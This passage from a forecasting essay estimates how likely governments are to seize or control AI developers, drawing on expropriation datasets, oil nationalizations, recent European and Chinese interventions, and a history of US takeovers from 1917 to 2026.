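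Even jhallard doubts that the staff's bargaining power will last, because every leading lab is trying to automate its own research. The argument is that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of practice dealing with. The most likely long-run outcome, jhallard thinks, may be that the government simply waits.

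If that is right, the table's fourth row applies, and seizure pays on revenue alone. Automation would also shift a lab's value from people, whom a government cannot seize, to chips and power, which it can. An AI developer would become more like a mine as its technology improved, the reverse of what Kobrin found for factories. Nobody knows whether AI can replace the last and best researchers, so forecasters should be wary of assuming a constant hazard rate over a long forecast.

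### A home government with several suppliers

Vernon described host governments demanding better terms from foreign companies, whereas an American developer has most to fear from its own government, which it would find hard to escape. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems is in the United States and China. Even if the developer moved its data centers abroad, American law could still apply to it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, suggests that jurisdiction over the centers' American operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after its export controls on chips.

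On the other hand, a home government bears more of the damage. Chile could ignore what Kennecott's shareholders lost. If American officials count even a tenth of the 80 a year that goes to the owners as a gain to the country, cooperation is worth 280 to them instead of 200. Other investors would probably react more strongly too. Wellhausen found that investors of the victim's nationality are most likely to respond to a broken contract, and in a domestic seizure most of the industry's backers would share that nationality. According to jhallard, investors would mark down every AI company if the government showed it was willing to nationalize one.

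The other large difference from Vernon's cases is competition. When Chile fell out with Kennecott, it had no substitute for the company's El Teniente mine. If Anthropic refuses a request, the US government can go to OpenAI or Google, whose best models are rarely far behind. The security value of seizing any one developer is therefore limited to what its model offers beyond the next best. A seized lab would also decline faster because its staff and customers could leave for rivals.

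Competition makes seizure less attractive, but it doesn't put the developer in a strong bargaining position. The manufacturers Kobrin studied kept their power where technology kept changing, because governments still needed new technology from them. The US government also needs new models, but seldom from one particular company, so it can punish a developer that resists and turn to another. This would change if one company pulled far ahead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or if all of them refused the same request.

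### Foreign governments that host data centers

The classic theory fits much better abroad. Data centers were the main reason the value of foreign investment projects grew in 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Many host governments are still offering generous terms. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is paying for the data centers of Humain, the national AI company, while the energy ministry builds power stations to supply them, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. The state is taking on the early risk in the hope that private investors will follow.

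The United Arab Emirates is an example of how bargaining power could shift to a host government. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* covers a 2025 plan for a vast data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States would reportedly allow the UAE to buy 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If Emirati leaders came to think that AI was too important to leave under foreign control, they could freeze payments or even try to seize the chips. Brookings warns that this kind of leverage would be hard to undo because moving a data center costs so much.

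A seized data center is still worth less than a seized oilfield. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that a state can't capture computing in any single place, because it also depends on chips, software and energy. In the mine example, seizure stops being profitable when the asset loses 17% of its value a year. A data center's building and power supply might lose value more slowly than that, but its chips would probably lose it faster, and the best replacements come from American companies. Yearly chip deliveries work like the stages into which Imperial Oil split its Cold Lake project, because the investor always has something left to withhold.

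Washington gave up part of that protection in July 2026, when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to the UAE. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), G42 can now buy millions of these chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. Washington could restore the restrictions, but threatening to stop deliveries would give it less leverage over a host that had already stockpiled chips.

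A host might be able to change the terms of a project without seizing anything. In 2025 it was still possible that G42 would own the entire campus and American companies would rent their share. The Emirati side could then raise the rent or restrict access, and neither would appear in a count of expropriations. Owning the building can also give a host little control. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites a study of 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, in which a few global technology companies kept control of the computing. Even if a host seized a site outright, the developer would keep its weights, staff and other sites, so the seizure would not resolve most forecasting questions about the seizure of an AI company.

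War has strengthened the bargaining position of investors who have not yet built data centers in the Gulf. Iranian strikes knocked out Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE in early March 2026, and they were still offline in July. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance would push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Gulf governments that want more data centers now have to offer better terms, and they have a reason to treat existing owners well while they seek new investment.

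## How often governments around the world have seized firms

Governments in developing countries carried out 625 recorded expropriations of foreign investments between 1960 and 2006, about two-thirds of them in the 1970s. This record is the usual starting point for a base rate of seizure, but it fits the leading AI developers poorly because they are mostly American companies dealing with their own government, rather than foreign investors in developing countries. The base rate therefore also needs to draw on more recent cases from rich countries and from China.

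### What the datasets count

Stephen Kobrin recorded government seizures of foreign firms from 1960 to 1979, Michael Minor extended the record to 1992, and Christopher Hajzler extended it to 2006. Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* combines the three. All of them count what Kobrin called "acts". An act is a government forcing any number of foreign firms in one industry to give up ownership in one year, so a government that takes ten foreign banks and a foreign railway in the same year has committed two acts.

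Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains why Kobrin did not simply count firms. A simple count would give each of the 233 tea estates that Sri Lanka took the same weight as Anaconda's copper mines in Chile.

| Period | Acts | Acts per year | Farming, mining and oil | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 136 | 13.6 | 37% | 26% | 38% |
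| 1970–79 | 423 | 42.3 | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| 1980–89 | 17 | 1.7 | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| 1990–99 | 22 | 2.2 | 32% | 14% | 55% |
| 2000–06 | 27 | 3.9 | 48% | 15% | 37% |

Acts of seizure peaked in 1975. The percentages after 1980 are based on very few cases. The jump in services in the 1990s, for example, amounts to twelve acts. Over the whole period, farming, mining and oil account for about 40% of acts, but only roughly 22% of output in developing countries. Factories account for about a quarter of acts. Communications, the category closest to digital technology, accounts for about 14 of the 625 acts.

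The totals are uncertain because the counts differ. Kennedy counted 598 acts of expropriation from 1960 to 1985, while Hajzler's figures imply at most 576 by the end of 1989. If the two agree about the years before 1980, Kennedy found 39 acts from 1980 to 1985, while Hajzler found only 17 in the whole decade. Both numbers are far below the 423 acts counted in the 1970s.

### From counts to yearly rates

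Kennedy studied 79 countries over 26 years, which gives

598 / (79 × 26) ≈ 0.29

acts per country per year, or about one every three and a half years. This average describes hardly any actual country. Just 28 governments committed 374 of the acts, an average of 13 each. More than 300 governments held power in those countries during the period, and the rest averaged less than one act each.

A later comparison by Hajzler gives a better rate for ordinary times. It covers 114 developing countries with an insurer's risk rating, of which 14 expropriated at least one foreign investment between 1990 and 2006. If the hazard was the same every year, then

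1 − (100/114)^(1/17) ≈ 0.8%

per country per year. That is the chance that a country seizes something from somebody, and a named company's chance is much lower. Suppose a country has 50 large foreign companies and an expropriation usually takes two of them. The yearly risk to any one company is then 0.8% × 2/50, or about 0.03%.

The figures of 50 and two are invented, because one act can cover a single firm or hundreds, and the dataset has no matching count of the firms that governments left alone. The value of what governments seized is just as hard to establish. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* that complete figures on American investors' losses were "virtually impossible" to obtain.

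### Why a few governments seized so much, and why they stopped

Kennedy calls the 28 governments mass expropriators because each took foreign firms in every major sector of the economy. He looked for common features in their histories and found that nineteen had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and seven through elections or a popular anti-colonial movement. Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago fit neither pattern. Nearly all 28 had a nationalist leader with the army's support and no strong rivals, and governed a country that depended heavily on foreigners, usually after colonial rule. Leaders who had taken power by force tended to regard contracts signed by the previous government as worthless.

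Chile had no recent colonial past, so Kennedy compared Salvador Allende with three other Latin American presidents who were attracted to state ownership: Goulart in Brazil, Perón in Argentina and Paz in Bolivia. The armed forces at first deferred to all four. Allende's case differed because foreigners still owned Chile's most important industry. In the other three countries, the state had already taken such industries or foreigners had never dominated them.

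Kennedy picked out the causes after he knew how each history had ended, so they explain the old wave better than they could predict a new one. His own 1992 forecast had mixed results. He expected a resurgence if debt and privatization made developing countries feel dependent again. The yearly number of acts of expropriation more than doubled between the 1980s and the early 2000s, but it stayed below a tenth of its 1970s level.

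According to Kennedy, Kobrin thought seizures declined mainly because governments had learned to regulate. A ministry with good engineers and tax inspectors could get what it wanted from a foreign company without owning it. If he was right, the low rate since 1980 partly reflects governments gaining control by other means, much as Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to do with AI. Kobrin also suggested that seizures declined because colonial resentment had faded and indebted countries needed foreign money.

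His remaining reason was that by 1976 governments had already taken almost all the foreign mines and oilfields. This is less reassuring for AI developers, because a hazard rate that fell when little was left to seize is no evidence about the risk to an industry that did not yet exist.

### Oil prices, institutions and imitation

Oil is the best-studied industry because nationalizations of oil companies are easy to observe and the world price is easy to look up. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin asked why a government would take over an efficient company when oil prices are high instead of raising the company's taxes. A tax that rose with the oil price would bring in money and leave the company with a reason to keep investing. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, no court can hold the government to such a deal, but in this one the government breaks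 the deal and seizes the company when the oil price is high enough.

They then tested this on data for foreign-owned oil producers around the world. Their summary on VoxEU, an economics site, describes an early version that covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Seizures were more likely when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when the political system placed few constraints on the country's leader. The result about institutions held when they compared each country with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect fixed differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

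Most of the 73 nationalizations happened in the 1970s, when oil prices were high, many states were newly independent and oil producers were copying one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to price. In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) tried to separate some of these causes with a statistical model of 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. He counted a nationalization only when a state set up a majority-owned national oil company, which gave him 45 cases since the 1930s.

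Mahdavi estimates that a rise in the oil price from its average to three standard deviations above it raised a country's yearly chance of nationalizing from about 1% to 4%. The chance was 3% for a full autocracy and less than 1% for a full democracy, though he rates the evidence on political constraints as weak to modest. Membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised the chance from 1% to just under 5%. Nationalizations elsewhere in the previous year also raised it, perhaps because other governments saw that the first to act could withstand the retaliation.

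In his sample, the modelled probability of nationalization for the United States reached 10% in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, but the country never nationalized its oil. Canada, also a rich democracy, created Petro-Canada the next year. A single non-event is consistent with a 10% forecast, but the model also gives low probabilities in years when a nationalization did happen. It gives Bolivia 4.8% in 2006, the year the country took over its oil and gas, up from 0.2% in 2005. It gives 0.28% for Uganda's new national oil company in 2012.

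The model also fails to predict Iran's nationalization in 1951, when prices were low and its leader faced fairly strong constraints for a non-democracy. Mahdavi attributes the nationalization to a sense of unfairness. For two decades, Britain had taken a larger share of the profits from Iranian oil than Iran had. Saudi Arabia and the United States had split the profits from Saudi oil almost equally, and Saudi Arabia did not nationalize until 1974. Two countries are too few to establish that unfairness was the cause, but the explanation fits Chile's resentment of Anaconda and Kennecott.

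The most relevant figure for an American AI developer is the one for democracies in an ordinary year, which is a little under 1%, or a little under 5% over five years. But that is the chance that a country nationalizes its oil industry, and it comes from countries where the oil companies were often foreign. For AI, the equivalent of an oil shock would be a sudden rise in what a government could gain by controlling a model.

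### Why investors go where governments seize

Hajzler found that oil and mining companies do not avoid countries with a history of expropriation. Farming, mining and oil attracted 35% of foreign investment in the countries that expropriated between 1990 and 2006, compared with 16% in those that did not. Greater natural wealth does not explain the difference, since these industries made up a slightly smaller share of output in the expropriating countries. The comparison covers only nine expropriating countries.

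His explanation is that risky governments offer better terms. A government owns its minerals and can sell the right to extract them cheaply, which it can't do with the workers and machines a factory needs. In his model, the government sets the price of those rights before it knows how high the oil price will go or how harshly the world would punish a seizure. A government that is very likely to seize must sell cheaply to attract any investment. A fairly trustworthy one does better by keeping foreigners out of its mines, so that a price boom never tempts it to seize them.

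Venezuela nationalized its oil in the 1970s, invited companies back in the 1990s with royalties as low as 1% of revenue, and then seized assets again. Bolivia has nationalized mines or oil in four separate episodes since 1937. Secrecy about mining contracts makes it hard to check whether countries with a high risk of seizure generally charge low royalties, as Venezuela did.

Farming, mining and oil account for 20 of the 49 acts of seizure between 1990 and 2006, or 41%. That is almost twice their share of output, but not much above their 35% share of foreign investment in the countries that seized firms. So part of the apparent risk of owning a mine comes from the countries where mines are located. By the same logic, cheap power and state money for a data center in the Gulf are poor evidence that the host government will keep its promises.

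### Seizures and compelled control in rich countries since 2022

The developing-country data leave out most of the governments that resemble Washington. Those governments have intervened several times since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Germany acted first, putting Gazprom's German subsidiary under a state trustee in April 2022 and taking ownership in November. In September, it also put Rosneft's German companies, which own stakes in three refineries, under trusteeship. Rosneft lost control of its shares in them but kept ownership.

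Germany's takeover of Uniper, the country's largest gas importer, was a rescue. Gazprom had cut its deliveries, and Uniper was losing enormous sums buying replacement gas for its customers. Its Finnish parent, Fortum, agreed to sell its shares to the German state for €1.70 each, though they might have been worth nothing without the rescue.

The British government initially took temporary control of British Steel. China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026) records that the Chinese group Jingye bought the company in 2020 for about £53 million. In 2025, Jingye said it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country to make steel from raw materials. Parliament passed an emergency law in a day, and ministers took over operations.

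The UK government nationalized British Steel in July 2026, citing jobs, construction and defense. Ingham (2026), in *British Steel nationalised as ministers refuse to let it go bust*, puts the number of jobs at 2,700. An independent valuer will decide whether the Chinese owner, Jingye, receives any compensation (*U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses*, 2026). Jingye called the government's offer "virtually zero" in a statement reproduced in Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). It has also opened consultations under an investment treaty, which gave it a claim but did not stop the takeover. Jingye was still seeking compensation in late August (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

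Nexperia is the closest of these cases to AI. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, and it is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In 2022, Britain used a new investment-screening law to make Nexperia sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales. In September 2025, the Dutch economics minister became the first to use a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods when he barred Nexperia from moving assets or replacing managers without permission. He feared that its chief executive was shifting technology and production to China. Nexperia's other executives went to an Amsterdam court, which suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

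China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The block was powerful because about 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The minister suspended his order within two months, but the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

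The dispute has since spread to more courts. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, from Nexperia and others. A Chinese court has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. In November 2026, the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's appointees are now looking for investors to take a minority or majority stake. The appointees deny planning to divide Nexperia, but Wingtech says they proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations from the rest.

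| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosneft's German refineries, 2022 | War and fear for fuel supply | Energy security law of 1975, amended in 2022 | None; Rosneft kept its shares | Trusteeship, renewed repeatedly |
| Uniper, 2022 | Losses after Russia cut gas deliveries | Rescue agreed with the owner | €1.70 a share | State owns about 99% and must sell most of it by the end of 2028 |
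| Newport chip factory, 2022 | Security review of a completed purchase | Investment-screening law of 2021 | Price paid by the buyer | Sold to an American chipmaker in 2024 |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Fear of losing technology and supply to China | Supply law of 1952, then company law | None; Wingtech kept its shares | Ministerial order suspended, court control continues |
| British Steel, 2025–26 | Threatened closure of the last blast furnaces | Emergency act for control in 2025 | Valuation under way | Nationalized in July 2026 |

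With the Gazprom subsidiary, that makes six cases in five years. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has 37 members besides the United States, so the estimated rate is 6/(37 × 5), or about 3% per country per year. The true rate is probably higher because the list is incomplete. The 3% estimate is several times the 0.8% for developing countries, but it includes trusteeships and a forced sale, which a count of nationalizations might leave out.

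All six companies had foreign owners, five of them Russian or Chinese. The governments intervened to keep fuel, steel or chips available, not to take a share of large profits. An American developer with American owners would not have set off most of these interventions. Still, they are evidence that strong courts and property law do not rule out seizure in a rich democracy. Germany and the Netherlands already had statutes they could use, and Britain passed one in a day. At Nexperia, the court has done more than the minister to separate the owner from the company.

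Control of the boardroom also gave the Dutch authorities much less than the whole company, because China controlled the largest plant. A government that seized an AI developer with data centers in several countries could face the same problem.

### China: control without ownership

A government can exert control over a company without taking its shares, as China did with Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma. In November 2020, shortly after Ma criticized financial regulation in a speech, regulators halted Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised about $37 billion. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Alibaba, Ant's sister company, 18.2 billion yuan, and the central bank told Ant to reorganize as a financial holding company under its supervision. By January 2023, Ma had given up control of Ant, and his share of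 the votes had fallen from more than 50% to about 6%.

The Chinese state also buys very small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. Another took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Neither would count as a government stake on a prediction market with a 5% threshold, even though a director who speaks for the Communist Party's internet regulator can give the state far more influence than the size of the holding suggests.

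Chinese AI developers now operate under a version of this system. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, calls it "state steering". Officials review security, influence who gets computing power, steer purchases by state-owned firms and require companies to register their models. Beijing could take over a leading lab, but it has less need to because it has so many other ways to influence AI developers. After a takeover, the researchers might also leave and the lab might fall behind, a problem Washington would face too.

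The Cairo Review lists conditions that might change this. A lab could become indispensable and resist guidance on military or security work, or a model could cause a serious security or political incident. Other possible triggers are a war over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or the discovery that Chinese labs were relying on computing abroad that Beijing could not control. Even then, according to the analysis, tighter licensing and compulsory access would probably come before any transfer of shares. The analysis gives no probabilities, but its prediction is consistent with the treatment of Ant, where the government got almost everything it wanted without becoming the owner.

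### What the counts leave out

The expropriation datasets cover only foreign investors who lost ownership, so they would omit what happened to Ant and Alibaba even if they ran to the present. The omission of domestic owners is a serious problem for anyone forecasting what Washington will do to an American company. In September 1982, Mexico nationalized nearly all its private banks, which were Mexican-owned, yet Hajzler's table lists no acts in banking for the 1980s.

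Counts of expropriations can also easily miss cases where a government's threats led a firm to give up control. In December 2006, Shell sold Gazprom just over half of the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project, after a Russian environmental agency had threatened its licence. Researchers could code that as an expropriation or a sale, depending on what they believe about the agency's motives. In 2007, as VoxEU recounts, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned their projects in Venezuela, while Total, BP, Statoil and Chevron gave up their controlling interests and stayed.

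Like Kobrin's measure of ownership shares, the counts leave out governments that only raise taxes. Andersson (1989), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*, notes that until the mid-1970s governments were putting pressure on foreign companies through taxes and takeovers at the same time. Even in the peak decade, then, the count of acts includes only part of the pressure investors faced.

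The datasets can also overcount changes in control. According to Kennedy, some analysts of Morocco argued that its expropriations never really happened, because the former owners went on running their companies. Observers said something similar about Trinidad and Tobago. The datasets are therefore better suited to forecasting who will own a developer's shares than who will run it. For forecasting who will run it, 0.8% a year is probably too low a starting point, because it excludes cases where governments took control but let the owners keep their shares.

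## When the United States has taken over private companies

Forecasting what Washington might do to an American developer requires a record of past takeovers in the United States, which Hanna provides in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. He favours public ownership and wrote the history to show that taking over the fossil fuel industry would have precedents. He counts a change in either ownership or control as nationalization, and he calls his list illustrative.

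Hanna's history can be checked against a table of earlier presidential seizures that Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion when the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 (reproduced on Justia). The table has 11 entries for the First World War, including five that Hanna leaves out, but it omits radio, which Hanna includes. Where the two overlap, they mostly agree on dates and reasons. The table ends with the railroads in 1950, so it can't be used to check Hanna's account of later rescues.

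### Four takeovers in the First World War

When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, the railroads employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the economy. The many competing companies coordinated badly, some refused to work with a new Railway War Board, and railroad workers were threatening to strike. In December, President Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 army funding law. A few months later, Congress promised each company its average operating income for the three years to June 1917.

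Those had been prosperous years, and the expected lawsuits never came. The owners kept title to the railroads while the government ran them as one network, repaired track and raised wages. The unions wanted the government to buy the railroads, but Congress rejected the plan, and the owners got them back in March 1920.

In July 1918, Congress let President Wilson take over the telegraph and telephone systems if national security required it. Supporters presented the law as a precaution against a telegraph strike, but Wilson used it six days after signing it. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so it told the companies' managers to carry on and later put industry executives in charge.

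The government guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend, bore the operating risks and raised long-distance rates by 20%. Hanna writes that the companies welcomed the takeover, though an AT&T vice president later denied having supported it. Higher prices, poor service and a strike turned the public and the unions against government control, which ended on 31 July 1919. Like AI developers, the telephone companies had fast-changing technology and large capital needs, and *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) argues that the episode shows how hard it is for governments to oversee such industries.

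The Navy badly wanted control of radio, then a young technology, and took it under a 1912 law on the day the Senate approved the declaration of war in 1917. According to Hanna, it ran about 50 commercial stations, closed all the others and overrode patents to speed up innovation. In 1918 it bought patents and installations from two large companies. Congress refused to make the takeover permanent, but the Navy would not return the industry to its previous owners because of their foreign connections. The business went to RCA, a new American company with close ties to General Electric.

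The army seized the factory of Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, in September 1918, after the company fired workers for joining a union and refused the National War Labor Board's order to take them back. The army ran the factory through a government-owned corporation until the end of January 1919. Smith & Wesson later received 30% of the compensation it had claimed, whereas the railroads received their full prewar income. The smaller share may have been a penalty for defiance, but the claim may also have been inflated.

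The Smith & Wesson order cited no particular statute. During the next war, the attorney general used it as evidence that a president could seize a company without permission from Congress. Frankfurter rejected that reading because the officers who took the factory believed they were acting under wartime legislation.

### Strikes and plant seizures in the Second World War

Frankfurter's table has 59 entries for the period between June 1941 and Japan's surrender, 51 of them connected with labour disputes. Most of the others involved late deliveries, high costs or bad management. An entry can be a single factory or a whole industry, and one order in May 1943 covered about 3,300 coal mines. Hanna's list of nationalizations includes a target that was already public, the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power.

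In a typical seizure, a labour board ruled on a dispute, the company or the union defied the ruling, and the president ordered a department to take over. *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) required the War Department to return a group of plants in Toledo, Ohio, within 60 days after production recovered. The department returned them after two days. S.A. Woods, a Massachusetts arms manufacturer that had rejected a board ruling, did not get its plant back for three years.

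The best-known seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a department store chain. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to accept the War Labor Board's orders on union contracts, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. "To hell with the government!" he shouted, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The museum names that act, passed in 1943, as Roosevelt's authority, but Frankfurter's table shows that the April order cited no statute. A wider seizure of the company's stores in December did cite the act.

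Roosevelt argued in December that tolerating Montgomery Ward's defiance would threaten war production. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) calls the episode a stark reminder of how the government has used its wartime power over industry. The case suggests that a government at war can define "essential company" very broadly.

Seizure mainly kept existing plants running, and the government expanded production by building its own. Dodge and Sitaraman (2026) write in *Public Factories* that it built and owned the vast majority of the new industrial plants that mobilization required. Contractors operated some of its factories. A forecaster who counts only seizures will miss much of the state's wartime role in industry.

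Truman kept seizing companies after World War II. He took over the railroads in 1946 and 1948, both times to prevent or end a strike, and again in 1950, during the Korean War.

### Rescues from 1970 to 2009

Penn Central, one of the country's largest companies, collapsed in 1970. The next year, Amtrak, a new public corporation, took over passenger services from 20 of the 26 eligible railroads. Those railroads paid Amtrak to take the services, which were losing money. In 1976, Conrail, another public corporation, took over freight lines from bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest. The government sold Conrail in 1987.

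Chrysler's rescue in 1980 gave the government control without ownership. In return for guaranteeing $1.2 billion of loans, a federal board gained the right to approve asset sales above $5 million and labour contracts above $10 million. The government also received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for about 12% of the company. It later sold them for a profit of $311 million. In 1984, a federal agency took 80% of the shares in Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, and replaced the bank's board.

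The rescues of 2008 and 2009 were much larger. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about 40% of American mortgages. The government put them into conservatorship, a legal status that gave it control, and took warrants to buy about 80% of their shares. It never used the warrants, partly to avoid adding the companies' trillions of dollars in debt to its own, but it took the companies' profits. It also took a 77.9% stake in the insurer AIG, which it placed in a trust with independent trustees.

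General Motors' chief executive resigned as a condition of aid. The company then went through bankruptcy, and the government received 60.8% of the new General Motors and sold its last shares in 2013. The size of the government's stake was a poor measure of its control. It owned 36% of Citigroup but agreed to cast most of its votes in proportion to those of other shareholders. At Chrysler, rescued again in 2009, the American and Canadian governments together received only 13%, yet in Hanna's view Washington controlled the restructuring.

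### Shareholdings since 2025

In the past, the government usually took shares or warrants in exchange for rescuing companies, as it did with several airlines after the September 2001 attacks. Recently it has also bought stakes in companies that were not about to collapse. It paid about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, mostly with grants it had already promised the company. 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026) reports that the stake was later worth as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion when the market dropped.

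The government had announced 37 such deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026). The companies are in industries such as minerals, energy and chips. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026) counts nine quantum computing firms in a single week of May. By late November, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News) had named the chip designer Nvidia as a possible next target.

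These deals make older records nearly useless for questions that count any federal stake. They are much weaker evidence about control, since Intel's managers still run the company. The government has more say over U.S. Steel through a "golden share," which it obtained in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president veto certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. The policy of taking stakes may not last. Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026) reports that market strategists expect Washington and the courts to scrutinize the stakes more closely.

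### The cases in one table

| Case | Trigger | Authority | Form of control | Compensation or price | Duration | Did the old owners get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1917 | War | Radio Act of 1912 | Navy ran or closed stations | Payment for some assets | Over 2 years | No; RCA took over |
| Railroads, 1917 | Congestion, strike threat | 1916 army funding law | Federal operation | Average prewar income | 26 months | Yes |
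| Telegraph and telephone, 1918 | Strike threat | 1918 resolution of Congress | Post Office control under contracts | AT&T's dividend guaranteed | 1 year | Yes |
| Smith & Wesson, 1918 | Defiance of labour board | Wartime laws, none named | Government corporation | 30% of claim | 4½ months | Yes |
| Eight other sites, 1917–18 | Failed orders, need for factory space | Mostly wartime laws, none named | Army or contractors | Just compensation required by law | Up to 2 years | Generally yes |
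| Enemy-owned firms, both world wars | Owners' nationality | Trading with the Enemy Act | Ownership | None when taken | Median 7 years after 1942 | Mostly no; sold |
| Tennessee Electric Power, 1939 | Public power program | Tennessee Valley Authority law | Purchase of most power plants | About $78 million | Permanent | No |
| 59 wartime seizures, 1941–45 | Mostly strikes | War powers, then 1940 and 1943 laws | Temporary operation | Fair and just compensation under those laws | 2 days to over 4 years | Generally yes |
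| Ten postwar seizures, 1945–48 | Strikes | Wartime laws, 1916 law | Temporary operation | Same rule | 9 days to 13 months | Yes |
| Railroads, 1950 | Strike in wartime | 1916 law | Army control | Same rule | About 21 months | Yes |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Strike threat in wartime | Claimed presidential power | Commerce Department control | None fixed | 8 weeks | Yes, by court order |
| Amtrak, 1971 | Losses | 1970 law | Public corporation | Shares or tax deductions | Permanent | No |
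| Conrail, 1976 | Bankruptcies | 1974 and 1976 laws | Public corporation | Payments to bankrupt estates | 11 years | No; sold to the public |
| Chrysler, 1980 | Near bankruptcy | 1979 law | Vetoes and warrants | Loan guarantees | 3 years | Owners kept it |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Bank run | Deposit insurance law | 80% ownership | Bad loans taken over, new capital | 7 years | No; sold |
| 747 savings institutions, 1989–95 | Insolvency | 1989 law | Closure and sale | None for most owners | Until sale | No |
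| Airlines, 2001 | Losses after attacks | 2001 rescue law | Warrants, little control | Loan guarantees | Several years | Owners kept them |
| Airport security, 2001 | Attacks | 2001 security law | Federal agency took over the work | None for lost business | Permanent | No |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Near collapse | 2008 housing law | Conservatorship | Capital support | Over a decade | No |
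| AIG, 2008 | Near collapse | Emergency lending powers | 77.9% held in trust | Rescue loans | 4 years | Owners kept a minority |
| Citigroup and GMAC, 2009 | Financial crisis | 2008 bank rescue law | 36% and 73.8% stakes | New capital | 1 and 5 years | Owners kept minority or majority stakes |
| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | Bankruptcy | 2008 rescue law, bankruptcy court | 60.8% of GM, small Chrysler stake | Rescue finance | 4 and 2 years | No; new owners |
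| U.S. Steel, 2025 | Foreign purchase | Investment-screening law | Vetoes | No payment | Continuing | Private owner runs it |
| Intel and about 40 others, since 2025 | Industrial policy | Varies; some untested | Mostly minority stakes | $8.9 billion for Intel | Continuing | Private owners run most |

### Base rates in crises and ordinary years

To estimate a yearly rate, we can define a takeover as the federal government gaining majority ownership or day-to-day control of a private American company that continues to operate. This excludes enemy-owned firms, negotiated transfers such as Amtrak, liquidated savings institutions, airport security and minority stakes. We can define the crisis years as 1917–18, 1941–45, 1950–53 and 2008–09.

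At least one takeover began in 11 of those 13 years, or 85%. Of the other 97 years from 1917 to 2026, only four (1946, 1948, 1976 and 1984), or 4%, had a takeover begin. Counting the Tennessee power purchase, Amtrak, the savings institutions and airport security would raise that 4% to 8%.

The rates change with the denominator.

| Denominator | War or financial crisis | Ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
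| Years since 1917, any company | 11/13 = 85% | 4/97 = 4% |
| Same, with 1930–33 and 1965–72 added as crisis years | 11/25 = 44% | 4/85 = 5% |
| Years since 1954, any company | 2/2 = 100% | 2/71 = 3% |
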